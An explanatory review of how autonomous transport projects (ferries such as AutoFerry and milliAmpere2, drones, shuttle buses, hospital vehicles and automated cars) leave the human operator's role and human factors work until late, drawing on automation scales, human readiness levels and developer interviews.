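# Human factors left late in autonomous transport: the assumption that people can monitor what has been automated

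## The claim and the transport projects behind it

Autonomous transport covers cars, drones, trains and ships in which software does some or all of the work of a driver, pilot or crew. In most of these systems, a person in the vehicle or a control room still watches and takes over when the software fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, a book chapter by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, examines projects on road and rail, at sea and in the air, roughly as they stood at the start of 2021. It concludes that developers often leave this human role until late. The industries, it says, seem to want to automate as much as possible and "assume that humans will and can monitor ...". The researchers work at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute.

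This belief can be called the automate-and-monitor assumption. It assumes that people will monitor the automation, which is false when nobody is on shift in the control room, however good its screens are. It also assumes that they can, which is false when an alert driver gets two seconds to understand a junction. Hoem and colleagues think that developers tend to examine neither part until they know what the technology can't do, and that they then treat the person as a backup who will adapt to whatever remains.

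### Human factors, fallback and the operational envelope

Human factors is the study of what people can perceive, decide and do, and the use of those findings to design equipment, tasks and organisations. For a ferry without a crew, it would cover how many vessels one operator can follow, what the control room screens show, and how long someone who has watched a quiet channel for two hours needs to make sense of an alarm. Designers can settle some of these questions on paper, but others need trials with real operators, and the project plan has to include time for them.

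The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, gives one example where the fallback is a person and another where it is the vehicle itself. In the first, a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene and prompts the person in the driver's seat to steer around it. In the second, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and calls for help. Engineers call this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition.

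An operational envelope sets out which conditions a system must handle and who is responsible for each. It grew out of a narrower idea in the SAE standard, the operational design domain, which covers only the conditions in which the automation itself can work, such as certain streets or daylight and fair weather. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, who also co-wrote the chapter, had extended this idea for ships. Heavy snow may be outside the design domain of a ferry's cameras but still within the ferry's envelope, if someone has the responsibility and the means to deal with it. Nobody can complete an envelope until the human role is decided, which is a large part of its appeal to Hoem and colleagues.

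Shipping regulators have since taken up the term. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). Under the code, the envelope should include how tasks are divided between humans and systems. IMO calls the ship's state degraded when one system leaves its own design domain but the ship as a whole can carry on within the envelope. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance and can test. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. A mandatory version should enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

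### What the automation scales ask of people

Cars, trains and ships each have a scale of automation. For cars, SAE International has six levels, from 0 to 5. For urban railways, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) covers grades of automation (GoA) from 1, with no automation, to 4, with no staff aboard. IMO used four degrees when it examined how its existing rules would apply to autonomous ships, as IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sets out. The steps that matter most for the human role are these:

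| Step | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Car, level 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and corrects at once |
| Car, level 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Need not watch, but must drive on request |
| Car, level 4 | Drives and provides its own fallback, under limited conditions | Nothing required while the system is on |
| Train, GoA2 | Controls the train's movement | Driver in the cab watches and stops the train in a hazard |
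| Train, GoA3 | Runs the train with no driver in the cab | Staff member travels aboard |
| Train, GoA4 | Runs the train with no staff aboard | Nothing aboard |
| Ship, degree one | Automates some processes and supports decisions | Seafarers aboard stand ready to take control |
| Ship, degree two | Responds to control from another location | Remote staff operate; seafarers aboard can take over |
| Ship, degree three | Responds to control from another location | Remote staff operate; nobody aboard |

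Hoem and colleagues' own table of the car levels contains a mistake that affects their argument. They describe the person at level 3 as a human "on the loop" who monitors all the time, which is a fair description of level 2. At level 3, SAE International states that the user "need not supervise" the system while it is on. The user has to be receptive, which means able to notice a request to take over and act on it. SAE International illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring with a fire alarm, which a person can hear without having monitored it. On SAE International's (2021) simplified chart for the general public, the level 3 instruction is "When the feature requests, you must drive".

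The standard expects the level 3 user to do slightly more than respond to alarms. If a steering link breaks and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take over even without a request, but the user need not notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror. The car must request a takeover early enough for a typical person to respond properly, and be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. An interview on the revised standard in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), described an even more demanding requirement, that the vehicle must manage every situation in which safety depends on quick action before it may hand over.

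The slip in the chapter is understandable. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels, and still found a gap between the clarity the levels provide and what these groups understand. But correcting the slip changes what a developer has to show. At level 2, the developer relies on a person being able to watch a mostly reliable machine for long stretches. At level 3, the developer relies on a person who may have been reading a message a moment ago to grasp the traffic scene and act in the time the car allows. The phrase "assume that humans will and can monitor it" fits level 2 cars, GoA2 trains and a supervised ferry. For level 3 cars, the corresponding assumption concerns the takeover, when control passes from the machine to the person.

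The levels of automation are not evidence of what people do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "role" to mean the part that the design gives someone, whether or not they perform it. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A manufacturer can therefore correctly assign a car to level 2 without checking whether its customers supervise the car. A railway line's technical grade also does not settle who is on the train. Community of Metros' *Research* reports that some metros put attendants on lines that could run unattended.

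### Ships without a control centre

The chapter's clearest case is AutoFerry, a project in Trondheim to develop an autonomous passenger ferry. At the start of 2021, the project had not settled who would operate the ferry or how anyone would intervene in an emergency. In theory, the operator was in the loop and could step in from a remote control centre. But Hoem and colleagues report that the ship projects they reviewed had focused on the technology, and none had built such a centre or planned its operation in detail.

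Some projects did plan to have a centre ashore. The builders of Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship whose start had slipped from 2020 to 2022, had scheduled centres to handle its remote and autonomous operation. Zeabuz, a company developing small electric ferries for cities, planned a remote support centre for its first phase. So their developers knew that someone ashore would be needed, but they had not worked out what that person would see and do.

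Early trials showed why this might matter. The small-scale version of AutoFerry ran into the harbour after its dynamic positioning, the system that holds a vessel in place, failed. Nobody was recording such failures systematically, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority did not require it. A preliminary hazard analysis of the ferry had considered people to some extent. The main hazards it listed included software faults, lost communications, kayaks that the sensors might miss, bad weather, and the handling and monitoring of passengers.

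A small test boat can manage without a control centre, and a team still learning whether its sensors work may have good reason to wait before building one. Waiting becomes a problem if the team meanwhile settles things that the future operator will depend on, such as where the cameras point or how much video the radio link can carry. Hoem and colleagues do not document AutoFerry's design decisions in that much detail. Their account shows that the human role was still open at a given date, but not how much of the design could no longer be changed by then.

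### Drones and their ground stations

For large drones in the United States, Hoem and colleagues give a rate of 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, against about one for crewed aircraft. They then round this to a rate 100 times higher, which is the top of their own range. They take the figures from an article by Waraich and colleagues. When that article came out, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (2013), in *Workstation design improvements for drone operators may reduce costs, mishaps, researchers suggest*, cited a US Department of Defense figure of 50 times the crewed rate. Fifty is the safer number to repeat, but even that does not hold for all drones. The US Air Force's Predator and Reaper had lifetime rates of about 7.6 and 4.6 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, although these rates depend on how serious an accident must be to count.

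*Minimizing Human Factors Mishaps in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Waraich, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) compares the ground control stations from which people fly 20 drone systems with ordinary computer workstations, and finds them up to 98% similar. It recommends a general standard for workstation design, which would therefore have suited the stations well, since standards written specially for drones were still years away. A badly placed landing gear button contributed to the loss of a $1.5 million drone in 2006, and glare on a screen may have led an operator to shut off the engines in mid-air, at a cost of $4.34 million. The recommended edition of the standard dates from 2007, so the 2006 design can be faulted only for departing from good practice that was already familiar. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reported 43 mishaps in the US Army and Marines over 2006 and 2007 that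 involved human factors problems with the control stations.

This is good evidence that designers neglected the operator's workplace. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because many of these aircraft had a person actively flying them from the ground. Human factors also do not explain the whole gap between drones and crewed aircraft, because drones crashed more partly as a result of more frequent equipment failures. Hoem and colleagues cite an estimate that drones went only about 1,000 hours between failures, far less than crewed aircraft, with most failures in the power, navigation and ground control systems.

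More recent figures are broadly consistent with this. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that human error accounted for 40% of mishaps with the Shadow drone in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. "Human error" in accident statistics can cover poor training and broken procedures as well as a confusing screen, and the Army's percentages do not separate them.

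### Shuttle buses and hospital vehicles

Norway has allowed tests of automated vehicles on public roads since 2017, and the chapter draws on SmartFeeder, a research project that followed small self-driving buses at five sites. The buses carried up to six passengers along fixed routes at an average of 15 km/h, with an operator aboard to watch and take over if necessary. Together they covered almost 22,000 km in summer and winter and carried about 40,500 passengers. Nobody was hurt. Snow, heavy rain, fog, roadside vegetation and light poles interfered with the sensors, and a cyclist passing close by would make the bus stop abruptly. The main danger in the mandatory risk assessments was a passenger falling during one of these stops.

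The project recorded when the bus made an emergency stop for an obstacle, when the operator slowed it, and when the operator drove it by hand. Those records could show how well people performed as the fallback, but the researchers were still cleaning the data when Hoem and colleagues wrote, and drew no conclusions from them. The pilots support the claim that buses of this kind needed a person aboard, but we don't yet know how well that person monitored the bus. A lapse of attention at 15 km/h is also much less dangerous than one on a motorway.

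St Olav Hospital in Trondheim has used a simpler system since 2006. Its 21 automated vehicles follow set paths at about 2 km/h, open doors, reserve lifts and ask people in the way to move. When a vehicle gets stuck at a door or lift, it alerts a control room that is always staffed, and the operator fixes the problem from there or walks over. The hospital has recorded 100 to 130 minor incidents a year, mostly small collisions with things left in the route. Each vehicle also makes around 15 emergency stops a year that require replacement parts, or about 315 across the fleet.

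Few settings are easier for automation than a corridor at walking pace, yet the service at St Olav still needs people to keep it running. Hoem and colleagues emphasise this, with some justification. But St Olav is hardly an example of the fault they describe, because someone there did decide what the human role would be. The operator has a room, a signal to respond to and a practical way of reaching the vehicle, and does not have to watch 21 moving vehicles in case one stops.

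### How far "most of the projects" can be trusted

In their general finding, Hoem and colleagues first write that they have seen "examples of projects" that did not consider the operator from the beginning. A few sentences later, they make the broader claim that "most of the projects" lack early human factors work in analysis, design, testing and certification. The chapter doesn't support this broader claim with a count or a list of projects sorted by when human factors work began, and it doesn't state how projects were chosen. The passage names drones, automated road vehicles and ships. It leaves out driverless metros, whose safety record the authors admire. They also treat crewed aviation as the model to follow, with the exception of the Boeing 737 MAX.

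The choice of early pilots also introduces a bias, because a project in its first years will look unfinished on the human side, and often in every other respect too. By the paper's own account, most of the ship projects had little operating experience. "Most" is best read as the impression of well-placed researchers who knew several of these projects closely.

In a more formal review from the same period, *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched research databases with fixed terms and ended up with 41 studies on road transport, 21 on aviation, nine on shipping and three on rail. These were studies of drivers and operators, so the counts cannot confirm or refute a claim about development projects. They do show that a car maker in 2020 had a fair amount of research to consult on trust, attention and takeover, while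 a shipbuilder had much less. Some of the apparent neglect of human factors in shipping may have been due to a shortage of research to apply.

Later work by overlapping groups of authors broadly agrees with the chapter. For *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) read 26 papers in full and kept the eight that reported empirical research on human factors or human-centred design at sea. They concluded that both research and practice were limited and lagged behind the technology. The review has a stated method, which makes its support welcome, but it included only papers that dealt with human factors, so it could not show what share of projects ignored the subject. It is also not independent of the chapter, because Johnsen is an author of both. Kim and colleagues (2026) discuss the SAE levels and do not test the claim about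 projects either.

The new IMO code calls for a written division of tasks, which is indirect evidence that not every project already supplies one, since regulators seldom ask for what everyone already provides. Even the code does not fully settle the human role. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points out that IMO defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention while also requiring human oversight, and that the code acknowledges this contradiction without resolving it.

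### Absent, late or ignored

Statements that a project "lacked early human factors" conflate three failings: nobody did the work, somebody did it after the main design decisions, or somebody did it in time but the designers ignored it. Requiring every project to carry out a human factors analysis would help where nobody did the work, but not where the designers ignored it.

Human factors work came closest to being absent in the drone ground stations, whose designers seem not to have applied a usable workstation standard that already existed. For ships, some work was under way. One of the eight papers that Saghafian and colleagues kept is a 2021 study by Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, who used human-centred design to work out how people in a shore control centre could back up an unmanned ship. Researchers were therefore doing this work in about the same year that Hoem and colleagues found it missing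 from the ship projects.

The chapter's main claim is that human factors were left late, and AutoFerry is its best example. Proving this would require knowing when a project settled the operator's task and when it fixed the parts of the design on which that task depends. Hoem and colleagues give roughly the first date, or at least a date by which the task was still unsettled, but they don't give the second for any of their projects.

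The chapter has little on human factors work that is done but changes nothing, and interviews are a better source. *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* (Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian, 2023) draws on interviews with 14 design experts, mostly from or close to the oil and gas, maritime and aviation industries. They were recruited through a Norwegian human factors network, so they were already inclined to think the subject neglected. One said of the official standards that "you can create a poor system and be in line with guidelines". Another described adding new support systems on top of existing ones, because that was much easier than touching equipment in use, and ending up with one more thing competing for the operator's attention. An auditor reading such a project's paperwork might still find the standard met and the human factors report on file.

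## How the human role falls behind the technology

A project can leave the operator until last without anyone deciding to do so. Engineers start with a function that software can perform, build it, and find out in trials what the software cannot do. By the time they need a person for the rest, they have already chosen sensors, installed a communication link and worked out how many staff they can afford, all of which limits what that person can do. This sequence is a simplification, because real projects overlap these steps and repeat some of them. A small passenger ferry without a crew is a good example.

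### From a working function to a leftover job

Projects choose the functions first. NTNU's *Autoferry*, the Trondheim ferry project's web page, lists as goals a ferry that comes at the push of a button, electric propulsion with automatic charging, precise satellite navigation with a backup, and a system to prevent collisions. Engineers can build and test these without knowing who will supervise the ferry. The page also names the head of NTNU's Shore Control Lab among the key researchers, so a technical list of goals doesn't prove that a project has forgotten people.

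Engineers choose many of the sensors at this stage, naturally with the software in mind. Radar that reliably detects a kayak may be all the software needs, but a person ashore would also want a wide, steady picture. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, point out that remote operators lose the vibrations, sounds and smells they used to rely on. A microphone on deck would restore some of this cheaply if someone requested it before the builders closed the cable ducts.

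Next, the team builds a prototype and shows that it works, usually with someone aboard in case it fails. That person can see the water and feel the boat move, while an operator ashore gets only what the communication link carries. The demonstration can therefore go well without showing whether the link can carry several video streams, or what happens to the video when the boat passes under a bridge. Adding capacity later may require new antennas and another round of tests.

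Trials then reveal the limits of the automation, and engineers tend to add an alarm for each. Johnsen and Aminoff describe how subsystems from different vendors can leave an operator with mixed design principles and fragmented information. Software engineers can change a single alarm in an afternoon, but ranking all the alarms is harder because it requires knowing what the operator should deal with first. That depends on the operator's job, which nobody has yet described.

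The same limits determine how much time the operator has to take over. Suppose the ferry travels at 2.5 metres per second, recognises a drifting kayak at 60 metres and needs 15 metres to stop. That leaves 45 metres, or 18 seconds, before it has to brake. If the system needs three seconds to raise the alarm and send it ashore, the operator has 15 seconds to find the right screen, understand the scene and act. Training may help the operator use that time well, but it can't extend it. If people turn out to need 30 seconds, the team has to slow the ferry, extend the range of its sensors or let it stop by itself.

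A person now gets whatever tasks the software cannot do. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the result as "an arbitrary collection of tasks", to which designers may have given little thought. She identified two general kinds of task: checking that the automation is operating correctly and, if it isn't, taking over or calling somebody more experienced. Crew numbers are difficult to change at this point. If the budget assumes one operator for five ferries, adding a second removes part of the saving that justified the automation.

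Human factors specialists may join only at the last step, to design the screen, write the training and plan the shifts. They can still do useful work, but it has to fit around what the project has already fixed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) says that changing a finished design can cost up to 60 to 100 times more. Its figures on design costs come from publications from 1992 and 1996, so the multiple is a poor guide to a ferry that can receive new software overnight. Johnsen and Aminoff report, from experience with control rooms, that the cost of change rises exponentially as a project moves from first clarification to operation, but they give no figure. It is safer to say that late changes to hulls, sensors and staffing plans cost more than early ones, and that nobody has shown how much more for autonomous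 transport.

### Leftover allocation and allocation from task analysis

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to the machine and which to people. In leftover allocation, designers automate every function they can and assign the rest to the operator. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes the term from an earlier classification by Rouse. That classification also includes comparison allocation, where each function goes to whichever of the two performs it better, and economic allocation, where designers automate a function only if this costs less than employing someone. Inagaki objects that leftover allocation ignores human characteristics. It can also leave operators unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for a function.

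The alternative is to begin with a task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and records what a person has to notice, decide and do at each one, and the information and time available. Suppose fog comes down while the ferry is halfway across. Under leftover allocation, the software detects that its cameras have become unreliable and raises an alarm, and the operator has to deal with the problem. A task analysis would show that the operator has to judge the visibility through the same fogged cameras. The team could then put a radar display in the control room, make the ferry hold its position automatically, or close the crossing when the forecast is bad. The last two take the task away from the operator, an option the team might never consider if it simply assigned the operator whatever tasks were left.

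Task analysis doesn't guarantee a good allocation. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015) observe that most allocation methods rely mainly on comparing the capabilities of people and automation, and treat cost, regulation and workers' health and safety as secondary. Such a comparison can be accurate on average and still go wrong because, as Inagaki notes, operators get tired and may struggle under time pressure. *Requirements for effective function allocation* therefore also requires that a person be able to perform all their functions together, including coordinating with the machine. A ferry operator might be able to calm passengers, talk to the harbour authority and steer, but not all at once.

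Some designers doubt that formal allocation is practical at all. In *The Future of Function Allocation*, Hancock and Scallen (1996) recount Robert Fuld's criticism that it was a problematic and frustrating way to design things. They were more concerned that nobody in the field had answered his complaint than surprised that he had made it. *Requirements for effective function allocation* acknowledges that many important features of an allocation may show up only in simulation or actual operation. A team therefore can't settle everything on paper before it builds.

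Building the technology first can reveal problems in how people and machines share work. In 1974, investigators on a University of Illinois project sponsored by the US Air Force were studying how artificial intelligence might assist pilots. By Rouse's account, which Inagaki quotes, they were initially concerned with "getting the technology to work". They then found that pilot and computer sometimes chose courses of action that were each reasonable but conflicted with each other. This led them to questions of function allocation, and eventually to the idea that control of a task could pass back and forth as circumstances changed. They might not have found the conflict without a system to try. Building first is much riskier when such a prototype becomes the product without changes to its sensors, alarms and staffing.

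### Two scales of readiness

Engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), on a nine-step scale that NASA developed in the 1970s. The scale doesn't directly measure whether the intended users can operate the technology safely. Heather James (2022) of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, who helped write a companion scale, has described an Army system that was not ready for human use. Its problems included incomplete task analyses and poor usability of key functions. In her words, "Engineers had not considered the impact of human performance to overall system performance".

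The companion scale gives a technology's human readiness level (HRL). Despite the name, it does not rate the fitness or training of individual operators. It rates how ready the technology is for the people who will use it. Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology*, trace the idea to a 2010 proposal modelled on the TRL scale. It became an American standard in September 2021, and the US Department of Defense has since adopted it, according to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). The levels of the two scales correspond one to one:

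| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Basic principles of human ability and behaviour |
| 2 | Concept or application | Human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Proof of concept for critical functions | Requirements for supporting human performance |
| 4 | Component tests in a laboratory | Models, tests of parts of the task, comparison of design options |
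| 5 | Component tests in a relevant environment | Prototype evaluation in realistic simulations of parts of the job |
| 6 | Prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Mature design, demonstrated in a realistic simulation or the real setting |
| 7 | Prototype demonstration in the operational environment | Full tests there with representative users |
| 8 | Completed system, qualified through testing | Approval in real operations with the completed equipment |
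| 9 | Success in real operations | Successful use, with continued monitoring of people and system together |

Level 3 matters most for function allocation. At this level, the standard calls for specialists to complete the task analyses, consider which functions people might perform, and begin work on training, staffing and maintenance. They then add the resulting requirements to those for the whole system. Users who resemble the intended operators should take part in tests by level 5. By TRL 7, the engineering design is essentially frozen.

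The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's draft of January 2021 includes a matrix that rates the risk when human readiness lags behind technology readiness. Up to technology readiness level (TRL) 5, a lag of one level means medium risk, two levels high risk, and three or more very high risk. From TRL 6, a lag of one level means high risk and two or more very high risk, because the design is about to freeze. These ratings are broad bands of risk to the project and its users, not accident rates. In the early stages, it is often harmless for human readiness to be ahead of the technology, since researchers can study operators with mock-ups before the software works.

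Austrian and colleagues are less strict about keeping the two scales at the same level. They assume that it is not always appropriate for technology and human readiness to progress equally, and that human readiness may stall or even fall during development. They also report interviews at Sandia National Laboratories in which experts preferred adding human criteria to the TRL scale over having a separate one. A single scale would make it harder for a project to advertise a high technical rating while its operators' needs were still unknown. But two scales are useful for the Trondheim ferry because a single number wouldn't show whether the technology or human readiness was behind.

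### milliAmpere2 and its missing requirements

At the start of 2021, nobody in the Trondheim research effort that produced the ferry milliAmpere2 had settled who would operate the vessel. NTNU had used an earlier prototype, milliAmpere, as a test platform since 2017 (Brekke, Eide and colleagues, *milliAmpere*, 2022). The new ferry opened to the public for three weeks in September and October 2022. It made almost 500 trips over a 100-metre crossing and carried more than 1,500 passengers (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry*, 2024). In an article about the trial, NTNU described Trondheim as having "almost turnkey technology" for such ferries, but a person would still be aboard to ensure safety.

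Johnsen and Aminoff later assessed the ferry and its shore control room against the HRL standard. They placed the technology at TRL 4 to 5, in the demonstration phase, but found that the project only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. The project had done extensive work on human factors, but had not documented it systematically or matched it to the scale. They filled the gaps by setting out how the operator's role changes with remote monitoring, writing guidelines for information and alarms, listing possible errors and misuse, and choosing measures such as workload and situation awareness. The ferry had already carried the public, although the scale places this work at the stage of basic principles and first concepts.

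Aminoff (2025), in *Mapping Human-Centred Design in Innovation-Driven Projects*, then describes the attempt to reach level 3. The work included task analyses for the remote operator, estimates of workload during a takeover, and a structured search for hazards in the control, propulsion and communication systems. Earlier in the assessment, a hazard study had identified alarms without a clear order of priority and slow takeover procedures as significant risks when control passes to the operator. One would expect such problems when engineers specify the automation first, although the study doesn't trace either of them to a particular design decision.

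The team had not reached Level 3. Its allocation of functions between the control room and the automation was preliminary, and its analysis of staffing and training was only partial. It had informal notes on glare and noise in the control room but no systematic study, and it had not documented what maintenance workers would need. It had not evaluated any data on human performance against its chosen measures. Aminoff's most important finding was that nobody had traced the human requirements into the ferry's system specifications.

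Whether a human factors finding is written into the requirements determines whether it affects the ferry. If a task analysis shows that operators need 30 seconds to understand a situation, the specification could require the ferry to stay safe for at least 30 seconds after an alarm. Engineers would then have to design for that figure, and testers could fail a ferry that didn't meet it. Without such a requirement, the figure may stay in a research report, and the ferry could pass every test without meeting it.

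The gap arose even though, according to Aminoff, human-centred design had been high on the agenda from the beginning. Aminoff counts 12 academic publications and nine student theses (apparently three master's theses and six smaller student projects) related to the ferry between 2019 and 2024. Researchers, students and companies had interviewed people, built mock-ups, run simulator trials and held workshops. But they had no central framework for keeping track of what they had learned, what was still missing, or what the project had decided about the operator's role.

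Much of this work also answered other questions. *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (2024) contains 884 paired questionnaire samples from before and after the crossing, along with 25 interviews, on whether passengers found the ferry safe, trustworthy and reliable. *Questionnaire dataset about user experience of an autonomous ferry* contains another 146 responses from a second public trial in the summer of 2024. A city would want this information before opening a service, but it doesn't show how many ferries one operator can follow. Park designed a screen for a remote operator of several ferries in a 2022 thesis that Aminoff reviewed. The division of work between operator and automation was still preliminary when Aminoff assessed it, so even a good screen could depend on guesses about what the operator's job would be.

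The charge that projects leave human factors until late only partly fits this case. Much of the research was done early, but it was turned into decisions about the ferry late. More studies of the same kind would have added publications without necessarily bringing level 3 closer. The reasons a project lets this happen, including money and the division of labour, need a separate explanation.

The human role lags behind the technology, but the size of the lag is less certain. Aminoff puts the ferry at TRL 5 to 6 in the abstract and introduction, but at TRL 4 to 5 in the case description, which agrees with the 2024 paper. The level may depend on what counts as the system. A ferry had already run in a real city with a safety operator aboard, which sounds like an even higher level, but that trial did not demonstrate a ferry with nobody aboard and a person responsible for it ashore. Neither paper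 applies the risk matrix from the HRL standard. Under that matrix, if the ferry is credited with human readiness level 2 after the extra work, the risk is high at TRL 4 and very high at TRL 5 or 6. Before that work, it was very high at all three levels.

These ratings are limited evidence. They concern one ferry, and Aminoff made the 2025 assessment alone and largely in retrospect, while working at the university that developed the ferry. Johnsen, the co-author in 2024, also co-wrote the Norwegian review that first criticised such projects, and manages the research project that funded Aminoff's paper. Both had an interest in showing that the scale was useful, though neither was hostile to the ferry. An independent assessor might have given different ratings, particularly for criteria that Aminoff judged partly met.

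A project can also score higher on the scale by documenting its work. Engineers and human factors researchers at the same university may have agreed on changes informally, and an assessor who looks for written requirements would miss them. Aminoff's wording in the discussion allows for this, since it refers to "no clear evidence" that the project had integrated the requirements. The papers also do not show that operators performed badly, or that a higher human readiness level would have made the 2022 trial safer. But undocumented agreements are a weak basis for a service that other people will have to run, and better documentation would not have supplied the missing performance data.

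### Other projects with both ratings

Comparable cases are scarce. Austrian and colleagues reviewed literature from 2010 to 2022 and found 14 case studies that used human readiness levels, all retrospective. They found no organisation that had fully integrated the scale into a large acquisition process and applied it successfully from the start. Their table names 12 of the cases, including a missile programme, a motor lifeboat and the ground control station of the Predator drone, but no self-driving car, automated train or autonomous ship. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* (Steelman and Handley, 2021) does give examples of how developers could evaluate automated driving systems at different levels.

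In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) use the two scales together for a different purpose, which is to decide which kinds of evaluation suit a design at its current stage. They studied a system at TRL 5 to 6 that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. They warn that leaving human factors and other concerns until late can lead to costly redesigns and missed hazards. This agrees with the Norwegian findings but doesn't add another measured lag.

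In the table by Austrian and colleagues, human readiness was ahead of the technology in two cases. Both involved software development, where designers can test screens with users before the program behind them exists. The technology was ahead in two others, an Army artillery data system and a robot for maintenance inspections. This robot seems to be the one the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society uses as a worked example in its standard. Engineers had developed it for another mission and then adapted it to crawl over an aircraft so that a person could look for metal fatigue from a distance. The robot was fairly mature, but its original developers had not evaluated it comprehensively with users, and the new task needed a new interface.

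The robot example shows that the human role can lag behind the technology even if nobody neglects the operator during the current project. When engineers reuse a machine, much of its technical maturity carries over, but much of the human factors work has to start again because the operator's job has changed. The same would happen if a company took a driving system proven with a driver at the wheel and installed it in a bus supervised from a control room.

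## Why projects put human factors off

When a project reuses a machine, the design of the operator's job can lag without anyone neglecting it, but that doesn't explain why human factors come late in new vehicles whose developers employ human factors specialists. The most direct evidence on these vehicles comes from people who develop automated cars. In *Human factors in developing automated vehicles*, Pir Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman (2023) interviewed ten people at five Swedish companies: four at Volvo Cars, two each at Volvo Trucks and Zenuity, and one each at Veoneer and Autoliv. Five were human factors experts, four were engineers and one was both. The researchers also spoke to two academics from abroad, mainly to help define the subject.

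The researchers took notes instead of recording, so the interviewees' words come from those notes. They also removed sensitive material about a company's shortcomings, so the worst cases may be missing. On the other hand, they found most interviewees through their own contacts and asked them what was missing in how engineers worked, which invites complaints. Ten such interviews can show how a cause works inside a company, but not how common it is across the industry.

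### Teams that have to find out for themselves

The companies were moving to agile development, in which small teams work in short cycles and change their plans as they learn. Previously, a human factors department wrote requirements and the engineers built to them, which one engineer remembered as easier. Agile teams expect to make their own decisions and dislike detailed requirements, so human factors specialists now have to share what they know mostly by talking to people.

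Relying on a human factors specialist works if one is present when the team makes a decision, or if the engineers realise they need one. A team adjusting how a car changes lanes may see only a geometry problem. But the timing of the indicator and the shape of the path also affect whether the driver finds the manoeuvre predictable, and someone has to point this out.

There were too few human factors specialists to put one in every team. One company tried this with interface experts, but "that did not scale". The alternative was a shared group that teams could consult. One expert thought specialists in such a group were less visible than those who belonged to a release train, a set of teams that plan and deliver together.

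Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same ten industry interviews in *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, adding detail but no new interviewees. Most interviewees reported little or no direct contact between human factors experts and developers. The experts' knowledge went mainly into the interface (the screens, sounds and controls) and much less into how the car behaves.

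Few interviewees mentioned running experiments with people, and those who did ran them only for new functions. Such experiments are expensive, and a development cycle may end before the results arrive. But lack of time does not fully explain why projects skip them. One human factors expert had seen colleagues spend "three person-years on things they have never tested with real humans" and then say they never had time for such tests, although three person-years would have left room for at least a small trial.

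Attitudes may explain some of this. Another expert complained that engineers sometimes thought human factors was about "putting nice wallpaper on the wall". A third said that managers would rather bring in a user experience engineer than change how the engineering department thinks. These are specialists' views of their colleagues, and specialists are likely to feel undervalued. The engineers interviewed were more sympathetic than these comments suggest, but engineers who agree to an interview about human factors are probably more sympathetic than most.

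### Ten proposed practices

Pir Muhammad and colleagues derived ten practices from their interviews. Four are for development teams, which should run their own experiments with people, reuse earlier experiments and their lessons, include human factors expertise, and decide deliberately what suppliers will contribute. Three are for human factors specialists, who should raise awareness among engineers, give teams questions instead of requirements, and supply checklists and design principles for the basics. The other three are for requirements managers, who should list what a team still needs to learn alongside its other planned work, make more use of prototypes, and record how design decisions depend on human factors findings.

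The last of these addresses a weakness of agile work, in which a team may keep the finished product but discard the studies behind it. Suppose a trial shows that drivers need ten seconds' warning before a takeover, and the team sets the alert accordingly. Two years later, another team shortens the warning to reduce false alarms. Ten seconds will look arbitrary to the second team unless the requirement refers to the trial, in which case they will know they have to repeat it.

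The researchers presented these proposals at a workshop with 28 people from industry and research, about 17 of whom answered each question. Everyone who answered agreed with recording the link between design decisions and human factors, and 72% agreed that developers should run experiments. Opinion was evenly split on giving teams questions instead of requirements, with 40% neutral. Two human factors experts rated the proposals for their own profession very low, while all the engineers rated them highly.

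The workshop measured opinions just after the researchers had presented their findings. It did not test whether the practices improve a vehicle. Asking engineers without human factors training to run experiments is also risky. If they test a takeover on colleagues who know the car well, they will probably measure faster and better responses than customers would give. The shortage of specialists makes this proposal attractive, but someone still has to check the experiments.

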